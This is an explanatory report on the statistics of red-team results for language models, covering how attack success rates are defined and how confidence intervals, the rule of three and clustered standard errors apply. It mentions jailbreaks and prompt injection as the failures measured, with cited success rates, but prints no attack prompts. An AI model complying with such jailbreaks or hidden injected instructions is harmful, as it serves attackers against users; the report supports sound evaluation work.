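# Statistical uncertainty in red-team results built on few harmful goals

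## How a red-team success rate is produced

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out where it fails. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the usual failure is carrying out a harmful request that it should refuse, such as a request to write a phishing email. A prompt built to cause this failure is called a jailbreak.

Red teams used to report mostly examples, but they now also report numbers, mainly the attack success rate (ASR), which is roughly the share of attacks that worked. Developers publish it in the safety documents for new models, and researchers use it to rank attacks, defences and models. Many of these rates are based on 10 to 300 harmful requests, usually with no indication of how far off they might be. How much confidence a rate deserves depends first on what the red team counted, and out of how many.

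### Fifty goals, ten attempts each

Suppose a team wants to test how well a new model resists a particular jailbreak. The team draws up 50 *goals*, each a harmful request or task that it tries to make the model carry out. In many studies, a goal is a single sentence. The team wraps each goal in the jailbreak and sends it to the model ten times. Each try is an *attempt* and yields one response, so the team ends up with 500 responses. Repetition is useful because a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce nine refusals and then a full answer.

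A *judge*, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides which of the 500 count as successes. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found all three kinds of judge, often in combination. Researchers used a classifier, a model trained to label text as safe or harmful, in 39 papers. They prompted a general-purpose language model to act as the judge in 35, searched the response for stock phrases of refusal in 14, and had people read it in 13. Judges make mistakes, but we assume the one in this example is perfect.

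In the invented results, the model refuses all ten times on 35 goals. Eight goals yield one success each, three yield two each, and two yield three each. On the last two goals, the model complies all ten times. That makes 40 successful responses in total. The team's table has space for only one "attack success rate", and several numbers would fit that label.

| What the team counts | Count | Rate |
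|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 40 of 500 | 8% |
| One-shot rate: share of goals that succeeded on a single scored attempt (here the first) | 3 of 50 | 6% |
| Any-of-K rate: share of goals with at least one success in K attempts (here K = 10) | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| Share of goals that succeeded on every attempt | 2 of 50 | 4% |

The 8% and the 6% both estimate the chance that one attempt at a typical goal from this set succeeds, and they differ only by luck. The 30% measures the share of goals an attacker would reach with up to ten attempts at each.

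Researchers define attack success rate (ASR) differently. Wan and colleagues define it as the proportion of attempts that succeed. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, count a goal as successful if any of up to K responses passes the judge, and they stress that the result is a fraction of goals, not responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, also hold that the rate is about goals, and they call the name misleading because it sounds like a fraction of attacks. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, apply a strict criterion, counting a jailbreak prompt as successful only if every one of k repeated checks returns a harmful verdict.

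The meaning of "attempt" can vary within a single paper. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models and divided confirmed successes by attempts, "not unique intents". One family of attacks disguises each goal in six different ways, and each resulting prompt counts as an attempt, which gives 46,956 attempts on 7,826 goals. Another family tries out and refines several prompts for each goal, and that entire search counts as one attempt. The two rates appear in the same table under the same label.

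More technical labels can also be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for what this report calls the any-of-K rate, while another used it for the success rate of the single best jailbreak template across all goals. They also found many papers that defined their metric ambiguously and left the calculation out of their published code. A reader who sees only "ASR 30%" may be unable to tell what the percentage refers to.

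### What more attempts do to the rate

The link between one attempt and many is simple for a single goal. Say each attempt at it succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. All K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

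1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which each attempt succeeds with probability p = 1%. With K = 90 attempts using the same jailbreak on the same model, the chance of at least one success is about 60%.

In one experiment, researchers sent 50 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. With one response per request, their strictest judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success on half of the requests, though an informal reading by hand put the figure nearer 42%. So for the same model and requests, the published rate could have been 0% or 50%, depending on the number of attempts.

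The formula reliably converts a reported one-shot rate into an any-of-K rate only when all goals are equally difficult. When goals differ, the correct calculation applies the formula to each goal with that goal's own p and then averages the results. Using the average p instead gives too high an answer whenever K is more than one. In the invented study, p = 8% and K = 10 give 57%, but the team reached only 30% of its goals. Half of its 40 successes came from the two goals on which the model always complied, and after the first success on a goal, further successes add nothing to an any-of-K rate.

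The same gap appears in published figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a very strong attack got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close to the reported figure, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, in one setting without safeguards, VentureBeat reported 17.8% on a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, where the formula gives practically 100%. Presumably some of the attacks tested had little or no chance of working however often they were repeated. Attempts may also depend on one another, since many attackers rewrite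 the prompt after each refusal.

The any-of-K rate can rise even when the one-shot rate stays about the same. Chouldechova and colleagues took 100 goals and drew 49 responses to each from Llama 2 under each of 49 settings, some of which made the model's choice of words more random. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, while the any-of-49 rate climbed as randomness increased. More randomness made many individual goals less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

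For this reason, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) recommend in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that researchers clearly distinguish "single-trial" from "many-trial" results. Readers can't work out one from the other without the results for each goal.

### How many goals there usually are

Most teams take their goals from a handful of public sets instead of writing their own. Beyer and colleagues list the sizes of these sets: AdvBench has 520 goals, HarmBench has 400, StrongREJECT has 313, and JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct have 100 each. Wan and colleagues found that AdvBench was reused most often. Some of the JailbreakBench goals overlap with AdvBench.

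Those are the full sets, and many studies use fewer goals. Beyer and colleagues cite evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 goals, often with little or no explanation of how the researchers chose them. The main reason for using fewer is cost. One fairly efficient attack needs up to 60 responses from the target model for each goal, with as many again from the attacking model and from the judge. Another reason is that AdvBench is repetitive. A common 50-goal subset, which Nguyen and colleagues used in 2026, removes duplicates and near-duplicates. Cutting 520 goals to 50 therefore loses less information than it would if all 520 were distinct, though how much less is hard to say.

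Some studies now use thousands of goals. Franco used 7,826, and *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) pools 11,279 from seven older benchmarks, some of them reserved for tuning the attack. Other studies still use sets of a few hundred goals or fewer. The experiments in *ATTCK-R* (2026) used the 100 goals of JailbreakBench and 400 from HarmBench. *LITMUS* (2026), a new benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer, starts from 117 basic entries. Monteuuis and colleagues used ten goals in part of their study, and they note that changing a single verdict then moves the rate by 10 percentage points. Large sets can also become small when researchers divide them. Franco's 7,826 goals fall into 55 subcategories, the smallest with 28 goals, so a rate for one type of harm may be based on only a few dozen goals.

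Beyer and colleagues want larger sets of goals but concede that 50 can be enough to show that an attack works if the effect is big. If an attack succeeds on 48 of 50 goals and plain requests succeed on two, no larger study is needed to prove that the attack has an effect. Small sets are a problem when the difference is only a few percentage points, or when a claim extends beyond the 50 goals.

### What the number is evidence for

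The team in the hypothetical study could write, "Within ten attempts, the jailbreak worked on 15 of our 50 goals." This statement describes only the responses the team has on file, so it is true if the judge classified them correctly, and it needs no statistical test.

The team could also write that "the jailbreak would work on about 30% of similar goals." This is an inference from the 50 goals tested to others that nobody has tried. It can be wrong even if the team did everything correctly, because the 50 may have happened to be easy ones. It also depends on which larger population of goals "similar" refers to.

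The team could also compare its 30% with another model's 45% and write that its model is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a statement evaluative. It contains an inference about each model and assumes that the two rates measure the same thing, and that this thing can be called safety. They give the example of a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the standard treatment. A statistical test can show whether the gap is likely to be more than chance. But if the researchers counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three for the standard treatment, the comparison is invalid however many patients took part. Comparing an any-of-K rate with a one-shot rate is the same error.

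People easily go from describing test results to drawing wider conclusions from them, especially when the result is zero. Anthropic reported that attacks on browser agents running its Claude Opus 5 model succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. The Decoder's headline was *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. "May have" is a fair hedge, but the result covers 129 scenarios and the headline is about a whole class of attack. The same article reports that in a more general test of prompt injection, attackers still succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns in its alignment section that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

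If a model has once written out working instructions for something dangerous, then it can do so, regardless of the sample size. Chouldechova and colleagues call this sort of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it yields examples and does not try to measure anything. One confirmed example may be all that a developer looking for vulnerabilities to fix needs. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how consistently the attack works across requests and models, or how much effort it takes. Repeated failures also don't prove that a model will never comply. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so the invented model might still comply on some of the 35 goals for which every attempt failed.

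Any claim that goes beyond describing the results or showing that success is possible must account for *sampling error*. Sampling error is the gap between the observed rate and the true rate that arises because the team drew only some of the possible goals and responses. It occurs even when nobody makes a mistake. If the same people wrote 50 new goals of the same kind, they might well get 11 or 19 successes instead of 15.

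Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For 15 successes on 50 goals, a standard method gives a range from about 19% to 44%. Adding goals narrows the interval slowly. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 goals, an observed rate of 50%, still give an interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. These intervals account only for random variation in sampling. A biased judge, or goals unlike anything a real attacker would ask for, can put the true rate well outside them.

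A method's *coverage* is the share of its intervals that contain the true value. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%. Statisticians can check this by simulating thousands of studies in which they set the true rate themselves. With few goals, or with a rate close to 0% or 100%, some popular methods for computing 95% intervals have coverage well below 95%.

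## What a rate near 0% or 100% can show

A developer hopes for an attack success rate of 0%, and the inventor of a new attack hopes for 100%. At both rates, the interval formula that most people learn first gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty.

In the simplest design, a red team draws n goals at random from a large population of similar goals, makes one attempt at each, and counts X successes. The true rate, p, is the average chance of success over the whole population. Every random draw has this same overall chance of success, even if some goals are much easier than others. The team wants to know how far p could lie from the observed rate, X/n.

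### The usual formula and where it breaks

Write p̂ for the observed rate. If the team repeated the study many times with fresh goals, p̂ would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), known as the standard error. According to the central limit theorem (CLT), the scatter for large n comes close to the bell-shaped normal curve, on which 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Since the team does not know p, it uses p̂ in its place. The result is the normal-approximation interval, also known as the Wald interval:

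p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured rate works well enough when the rate is near 50%. In the example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 goals succeed, so the standard error is 4.08 percentage points and the interval runs from 42.0% to 58.0%. They use a more cautious method and get a similar interval, 41.7% to 58.3%.

If none of 50 goals succeeds, p̂ is zero, so the product under the square root is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The same would happen with five goals or 5,000. If all 50 succeed, the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Taken at face value, either interval would mean that the team knows the true rate exactly.

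The formula can also produce impossible values. One success on 50 goals gives an interval from −1.9% to 5.9%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) state that the lower end falls below zero whenever p̂ is above zero but less than 1/(1 + n/1.96²). In a study with 14 or more goals, this happens with one, two or three successes, and never with four or more. Likewise, one, two or three failures push the upper end above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues got impossible values at both ends when they computed intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics contest.

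The interval has zero width because the standard error is calculated from p̂, so an observed rate of zero makes the estimated scatter zero too. Yet a model with a true rate of 1% would produce no successes on 50 goals about 60% of the time. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) reviewed 11 popular textbooks and found advice such as using the formula only when successes and failures each number at least five (or ten). They consider these rules unreliable, but a result of 0 out of 50 does not meet even them.

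### What zero successes rule out

The chance of seeing zero successes can be calculated exactly. If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n goals fail is (1 − p)^n, as with repeated attempts at one goal. For 50 goals, this chance is 36% if the true rate is 2%, 7.7% if it is 5%, and 0.5% if it is 10%. Zero successes in 50 goals is therefore easily consistent with a true rate of 2%, but hardly consistent with 10%.

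The upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to some agreed small value. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so the limit solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.025, which gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

A team that sees no successes on 50 goals can say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the true success rate is no higher than 7.1%, or about one in 14.

A team that cares only about the upper end can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at that end. The formula becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/n), and the limit for 50 goals drops from 7.1% to 5.8%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient has the side effect being studied, and they warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The two-sided and one-sided limits are both correct for the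 same data, so a report has to state which it gives, and the team should choose before it sees the result.

The one-sided limit has a well-known shortcut. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. It gives 6% for 50 goals, against an exact 5.8%, but 30% for ten goals, where the exact limit is 25.9%. (For the two-sided limit, the same steps give about 3.7/n.)

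Medicine has used the rule for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, at a time when enthusiasts for keyhole surgery were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and it also applies to subgroups of patients.

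Subgroup size matters in red teaming too. The smallest category in Franco's study had 28 goals. If no attack had succeeded on any of them, the one-sided upper limit on that category's success rate would be about 10%, however many thousands of goals the study contained overall. Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If we treat the scenarios as independent goals with one attempt each, the two-sided formula gives an upper limit of 2.8% on the true rate.

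The article on drug safety also mentions that the rule can assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The same can happen with models. Zero successes on 50 goals gives a two-sided upper limit of 7.1%, and zero on 300 gives 1.2%. This doesn't show that the first model is more dangerous, since the two results differ only in the amount of testing.

### Three intervals that work at the ends

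The calculation so far covers only zero successes. For other results, such as one success or 49 out of 50, there are three common alternatives to the normal approximation.

The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal curve but repairs the standard error. The team goes through every possible true rate p and asks whether p̂ lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, calculating the standard error from that p instead of from p̂. The interval contains all the rates for which the answer is yes. Finding its ends means solving a quadratic equation, and the solution is

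(X + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z / (n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4), with z = 1.96.

Since z²/2 is about 1.92, the centre of the interval is the rate the team would have observed with roughly two more successes and two more failures, so it lies further from 0% or 100% than the observed rate does. For zero successes, the interval runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84).

*NetInjectBench* (2026) reports Wilson intervals for a benchmark in which AI agents that manage computer networks come across hidden malicious instructions. With one defence in place, the agents took no unsafe action in 240 attack scenarios, and the paper gives an upper limit of 1.58% (3.84/243.84). It describes the result as an estimate for the sample tested.

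The *Clopper-Pearson interval* does without the normal curve and extends the argument for zero successes to any count. Its lower end is the rate at which X or more successes would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. Its upper end is the rate at which X or fewer would have that probability. A computer can find both as points on a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Writing B(q; a, b) for the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the ends are

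B(0.025; X, n − X + 1) and B(0.975; X + 1, n − X).

The interval's lower end is 0 when there are no successes, and its upper end is 1 when there are no failures. Statisticians call this interval exact because its coverage never falls below 95%, but that guarantee makes it wider than the alternatives. Thulin (2013) calculates in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that it is on average about 1/n wider than the Wilson interval, or about two percentage points for 50 goals. Thulin notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals anyway, while Brown and colleagues call this one "wastefully conservative".

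The *Bayesian interval* starts from a different idea of probability. The team first writes down a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before any testing. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After X successes on n goals, the updated distribution is Beta(X + 1, n − X + 1), and its middle 95% is the interval:

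B(0.025; X + 1, n − X + 1) to B(0.975; X + 1, n − X + 1).

If the prior is right, the true rate lies in this range with 95% probability. A confidence interval does not support that statement, although people often read it that way.

The table gives two-sided 95% intervals from all four methods.

| Successes | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
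| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% | 0.05% to 7.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 1.2% | 0.01% to 1.2% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.05% to 10.6% | 0.5% to 10.4% |
| 49 of 50 | 94.1% to 101.9% | 89.5% to 99.6% | 89.4% to 99.95% | 89.6% to 99.5% |
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

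With 50 or more goals, the choice among the last three columns barely changes the upper limit for zero successes. Even with ten goals the difference is only about three percentage points, and the limit is so high that the result is not very informative anyway. Any of the three will do, as long as the team avoids the normal approximation. The Bayesian interval's lower end lies slightly above zero even when nothing succeeded, because the interval cuts 2.5% off each tail. A team with zero successes can avoid this by reporting only an upper limit.

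As the row for one success shows, a single success on 50 goals raises the upper limit from about 7% to more than 10%. The limit therefore rises by about half if the judge wrongly marks one response as a success or the team draws one easier goal that the attack achieves.

Near 50%, the intervals are much wider in percentage points. *NetInjectBench* reports 25.6% unsafe actions for a defence that relied only on instructions in the prompt, with a Wilson interval from 20.5% to 31.5%. That interval is 11 points wide, compared with 1.6 for the defence with no failures. In relative terms, though, the result near zero is less precise. In the example with 75 successes on 150 goals, the highest plausible rate is about 1.4 times the lowest. With no successes on 150 goals, the exact upper limit is 2.4%, but the true rate could also be 0.024% or zero. The difference between 2.4% and 0.024% matters a great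 deal when estimating how often a deployed model will fail.

### Where the prior comes in

Beyer and colleagues mistakenly write that the Clopper-Pearson interval follows from a uniform prior, but the error makes little difference in practice. The formula they print is the Clopper-Pearson formula, and 41.7% to 58.3% is the correct interval for it. A uniform prior would have given 42.1% to 57.9%.

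Thulin shows that the lower end of the Clopper-Pearson interval is the lower end that a uniform prior would give if the team deleted one success from its data. The upper end is the one a uniform prior would give if the team deleted one failure instead. Each deletion moves its end of the interval outwards. For example, with zero successes in 50 goals, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/50), which is exactly the uniform-prior upper limit for zero successes in 49 goals. Thulin describes the Clopper-Pearson interval as the Bayesian interval with the prior information removed.

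With zero successes, the result depends heavily on the choice of the uniform prior, even though that prior looks neutral. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compare several priors that statisticians consider uninformative. With no events in ten trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a popular alternative, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. For zero successes on ten goals, Brown and colleagues list a two-sided upper limit of 21.7% under this prior, compared with 28.5% under the uniform one.

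Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use what they already know. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and nobody had reason to expect the new one to be far worse. With a prior built on that knowledge, the limit falls to 0.11%. A uniform prior assumes before any testing that the risk is as likely to be above 50% as below it, which is absurd for a contrast agent.

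Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior for tests of language models because they want the results alone to determine the error bars. Their position seems stronger for published safety claims. The same 167 patients gave a limit of 1.8% or 0.11% depending on the prior, and a developer confident in a new model could lower its reported limit in the same way without testing more goals. The reasonable expectation that a new model resembles the last one may also be wrong if someone has since invented a better jailbreak. An informative prior is easier to defend inside a company, where the people making the decision can argue about it.

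Winkler and colleagues are more convincing when they warn against treating an upper limit as an estimate. When Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the test had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no known false positives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate put the chance that she had the disorder at 1.8%, while using their best estimate of the rate put it at 5.3%, so the supposedly cautious figure made the disorder look less likely. A developer would make a similar error by taking the upper limit of 7.1% as the old model's rate after attacks succeeded on 0 of 50 goals, and then announcing that the new model, at 2%, was safer. If a single figure is needed, the average of the updated distribution is a better choice. With a uniform prior and no successes in n goals, that average is 1/(n + 2), or 1.9% for 50 goals.

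### When every goal succeeds

The same applies in reverse to an attack that works on every goal. The exact lower limit is 0.025^(1/n), which is 69.2% for ten goals, 92.9% for 50, 96.4% for 100 and 98.8% for 300. An attack with a reported "100% ASR" on 50 goals could therefore still fail on one similar goal in 14. With ten goals, it could fail on three in ten.

A few percentage points of uncertainty usually matter less near 100% than near 0%. A developer has to fix a jailbreak whether it works on 93% of goals or all of them, but the decision to release a model could easily depend on whether the true rate is 0% or 7%. Uncertainty about a perfect score matters mainly when researchers use that score to rank one attack above another.

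### How many goals it takes to bound a rare failure

A team can also start from the limit it would like to report and work out how many goals it needs. Carter and Woolson do this for pilot studies. If the acceptable rate is p₀ and no event occurs, the required number is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀), rounded up,

for one-sided 95% confidence. In their example, up to 31% of patients on the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. At the looser confidence level of 90%, a trial of a protective treatment needs only seven patients without hearing loss to show that the rate is below 31%.

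Red teams usually want to exclude much lower rates, and the numbers grow quickly.

| Rate to exclude | Goals needed with no success | Goals needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Showing that a rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many goals. JailbreakBench's 100 goals are too few to show that the rate is below 1%, even if the model refuses them all. StrongREJECT's 313 are just enough if the model refuses them all and the goals are independent. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 goals, several times as many as any popular public set contains.

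These are also the smallest numbers that can work, and a team that plans for them will often miss its target even when the true rate is below it. Suppose the target is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%. The chance of getting through 299 goals without a success is then only 22%. Even with a true rate of 0.1%, about a quarter of such tests would produce at least one success and miss the target. A team can allow for one success by planning 473 goals from the start. These formulas don't cover adding goals after a success until the limit looks acceptable.

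### A 7% limit in everyday use

Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 goals, sees no successes, and releases it. Users then send it 10,000 harmful requests of the same kind every day. If the true rate were at the upper limit of 7.1%, the model would give about 700 harmful answers a day, but the test result is also consistent with none. With 299 goals and no successes, the one-sided upper limit would be 100 harmful answers a day, and with 2,995 goals it would be ten. People who try again after a refusal would add to these numbers.

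This reading depends on the phrase "of the same kind", because the formulas assume that the team drew its goals at random from the population it wants to describe. Chouldechova and colleagues ask red teams to make that population explicit by specifying a "goal distribution", which states what harmful requests are possible and how likely each one is. They also ask for precise criteria for success and for the conditions of the attack. The observed rate estimates a definite quantity only when all of these are specified. It is unclear what population hand-written goals represent.

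The resulting error can go in either direction. The real rate is higher if the writers chose blatant requests that any well-trained model refuses, and lower if they looked for the hardest cases they could think of. Beyer and colleagues give reasons to worry that it is higher. They describe the common sets as short, repetitive, single-message requests in English, and suspect that this narrowness helps explain why simple tricks such as translating a request have worked so well.

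More goals of the same sort would not help. The 50 goals might cover ten topics but miss an eleventh on which the model always complies. If that topic makes up 8% of the harmful requests users send, the true rate is at least 8%, above the calculated limit of 7.1%. Testing 3,000 goals on the original ten topics would lower that limit to about 0.1% without changing the true rate.

Mistakes by the judge can raise the limit further. If the judge misses one real success in ten, zero recorded successes on 50 goals are consistent with a true rate of up to 7.9%.

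A team can get closer to the interpretation it wants by changing where its goals come from. Beyer and colleagues suggest searching collections of real chats for requests for harmful information. If a team drew its 50 goals at random from such requests, its 7.1% limit would apply to the requests in that collection, whereas if it wrote the goals itself, the limit would apply at best to other goals the same people might have written.

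## Why repeated attempts are not extra goals

The standard intervals for a proportion assume independent results, which a red team gets by making one attempt at each of n randomly drawn goals. Many teams instead make ten or twenty attempts at each goal and end up with hundreds of responses from a few dozen goals. If they use the number of responses as n, the interval is usually too narrow for any claim about goals they did not test.

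Suppose a team picks a goal at random and the model complies on the first attempt. The goal is then probably one of the easier ones, so a second attempt at it is more likely to succeed than an attempt at some other goal. This holds even if the attempts at a given goal are independent of each other, as the any-of-K formula assumes, because they still share that goal's chance of success. The attempts at one goal form what statisticians call a *cluster*, a group of results that tend to agree because they share something.

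### Two sources of error

The observed rate can miss the population's true rate for two reasons. The team may have drawn goals that are easier or harder than average, and the model's random choice of words may have produced more or fewer successes than usual on those goals. These errors are unrelated, so their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score in this way. For n goals with K attempts at each, the variance of the observed rate is

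(between-goal variance + within-goal variance / K) / n.

The between-goal variance measures how much the chance of success, p, differs from goal to goal. The within-goal variance is the average across goals of p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt at a goal whose chance of success is p. Both contribute to the uncertainty in the estimated average success rate, but more attempts per goal reduce only the within-goal contribution, while more goals reduce both.

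If a red team makes 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and the chances of success in the population of goals are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-goal variance is 1/12 and the within-goal variance is 1/6. The variance of the overall success rate is then (1/12 + 1/120)/10, or about 0.0092, so the standard error is 9.6 percentage points. Treating all 200 responses as independent gives √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 points. If half the attempts succeed, the 95% interval is 31% to 69% with the correct standard error and 43% to 57% with the pooled one.

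The same 200 responses would be worth far more if the team spread them over more goals.

| Goals | Attempts at each | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 3.5 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.1 | 150 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.0 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.6 | 27 |

Extra attempts help at first. With ten goals, the standard error falls from 15.8 points with one attempt per goal to 9.6 points with 20, but it can never fall below 9.1. Miller calculates that in this evenly spread case a second attempt cuts the variance by a third, four attempts cut it by half, and further attempts can cut it by at most two thirds. Miller advises against adding more attempts once the within-goal variance divided by the number of attempts per goal is much smaller than the between-goal variance.

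In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same split and try it on simulated results for 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The average success rate was 48%. The pooled standard error was 2.5 percentage points, while the correct one was 7.3. When they extended the simulation to 100 attempts per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, although there were still only 20 tasks.

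Miller advises against trying to remove the within-goal variance by setting the model's temperature to zero (temperature controls how random its choice of words is). In an idealised test with one-word answers, a model at temperature zero always succeeds on the questions it usually got right and always fails on those it usually got wrong. If its chances of success were previously spread evenly from 0 to 1, the within-question variance drops to zero but the between-question variance triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error for ten questions is then 15.8 points regardless of the number of attempts.

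### What an extra attempt is worth

The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, is the between-goal variance divided by the sum of the between-goal and within-goal variances. It is 0 if every goal has the same chance of success, and 1 if every goal either always succeeds or never does. In the evenly spread example, it is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or one third. It is also the correlation between two attempts at the same randomly drawn goal, so we can use it to easily calculate how clustering affects the variance.

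Call the total variance of one attempt V. The number of successes in K independent attempts has variance KV. If the attempts are all at one goal, each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different attempts adds a covariance of ρV. The variance of the number of successes is then

KV + K(K − 1)ρV = KV × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the *design effect*, the ratio of the variance to what it would be with the same number of independent attempts. For 20 attempts per goal and ρ = 1/3, it is 7.33, so 200 attempts give the same precision as 200/7.33, or about 27, independent ones. As K grows, the equivalent number of independent attempts approaches n/ρ, so even a million attempts at the ten goals would give no more precision than 30 independent ones.

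### Computing the standard error from results

A red team does not know the true variances, but it can estimate the standard error directly from its results. Miller gives a formula for the *clustered standard error*, a tool from the social sciences, and presents it for exam questions that come in groups. For attempts grouped by goal, it reads

√[ SE₀² + (1/N²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ].

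N is the total number of responses, and SE₀ is the pooled standard error, which treats all N as independent. The score s_{i,c} is 1 if attempt i at goal c succeeded and 0 if it failed, and s̄ is the overall success rate. For every pair of different attempts i and j at the same goal, the triple sum adds the product of their scores' differences from s̄. The product is positive if both attempts succeeded or both failed, and negative if the outcomes differ. If attempts at the same goal have the same outcome no more often than attempts at different goals, the products roughly cancel out and the pooled standard error is about right. If attempts at the same goal always have the same outcome, the formula gives the standard error for n goals with one attempt at each.

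When every goal gets the same number of attempts, the calculation becomes much simpler. Apart from a tiny correction, the clustered standard error equals

(1/n) × √[ Σ_c (p̂_c − s̄)² ],

where p̂_c is the observed success rate on goal c. In other words, the team can reduce each goal to a single number, its own success rate, and work with those n numbers.

In the invented study, 8% of the 500 attempts succeeded. The pooled standard error is 1.2 points, which gives an interval from about 6% to 10%, while the clustered standard error is 2.9 points, which gives an interval from about 2% to 14%. The 500 attempts provide about as much precision as 90 independent ones would. More than 80% of the clustered variance comes from the two goals on which the model always complied, and a new set of 50 goals might easily include no such goals or as many as five.

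An any-of-K rate needs no correction for repeated attempts, because each goal contributes only one outcome. In the Llama 2 experiment, Nguyen and colleagues reduced 5,000 responses, 100 for each of 50 requests, to 50 outcomes. Of these, 25 were successes, which gives a Wilson interval of 37% to 63%.

### All-or-nothing goals

Clustering reduces the effective sample size most when all attempts at a goal have the same outcome. Suppose a team makes 20 attempts at each of ten goals, and the model complies every time on one goal and refuses every time on the other nine. Pooling the attempts gives 20 successes in 200 and a Wilson interval of roughly 7% to 15%. But ρ is 1 and the design effect is 20, so the 200 attempts provide only as much information as ten independent ones. The result is equivalent to one success on ten goals, for which the Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.3% to 44.5%.

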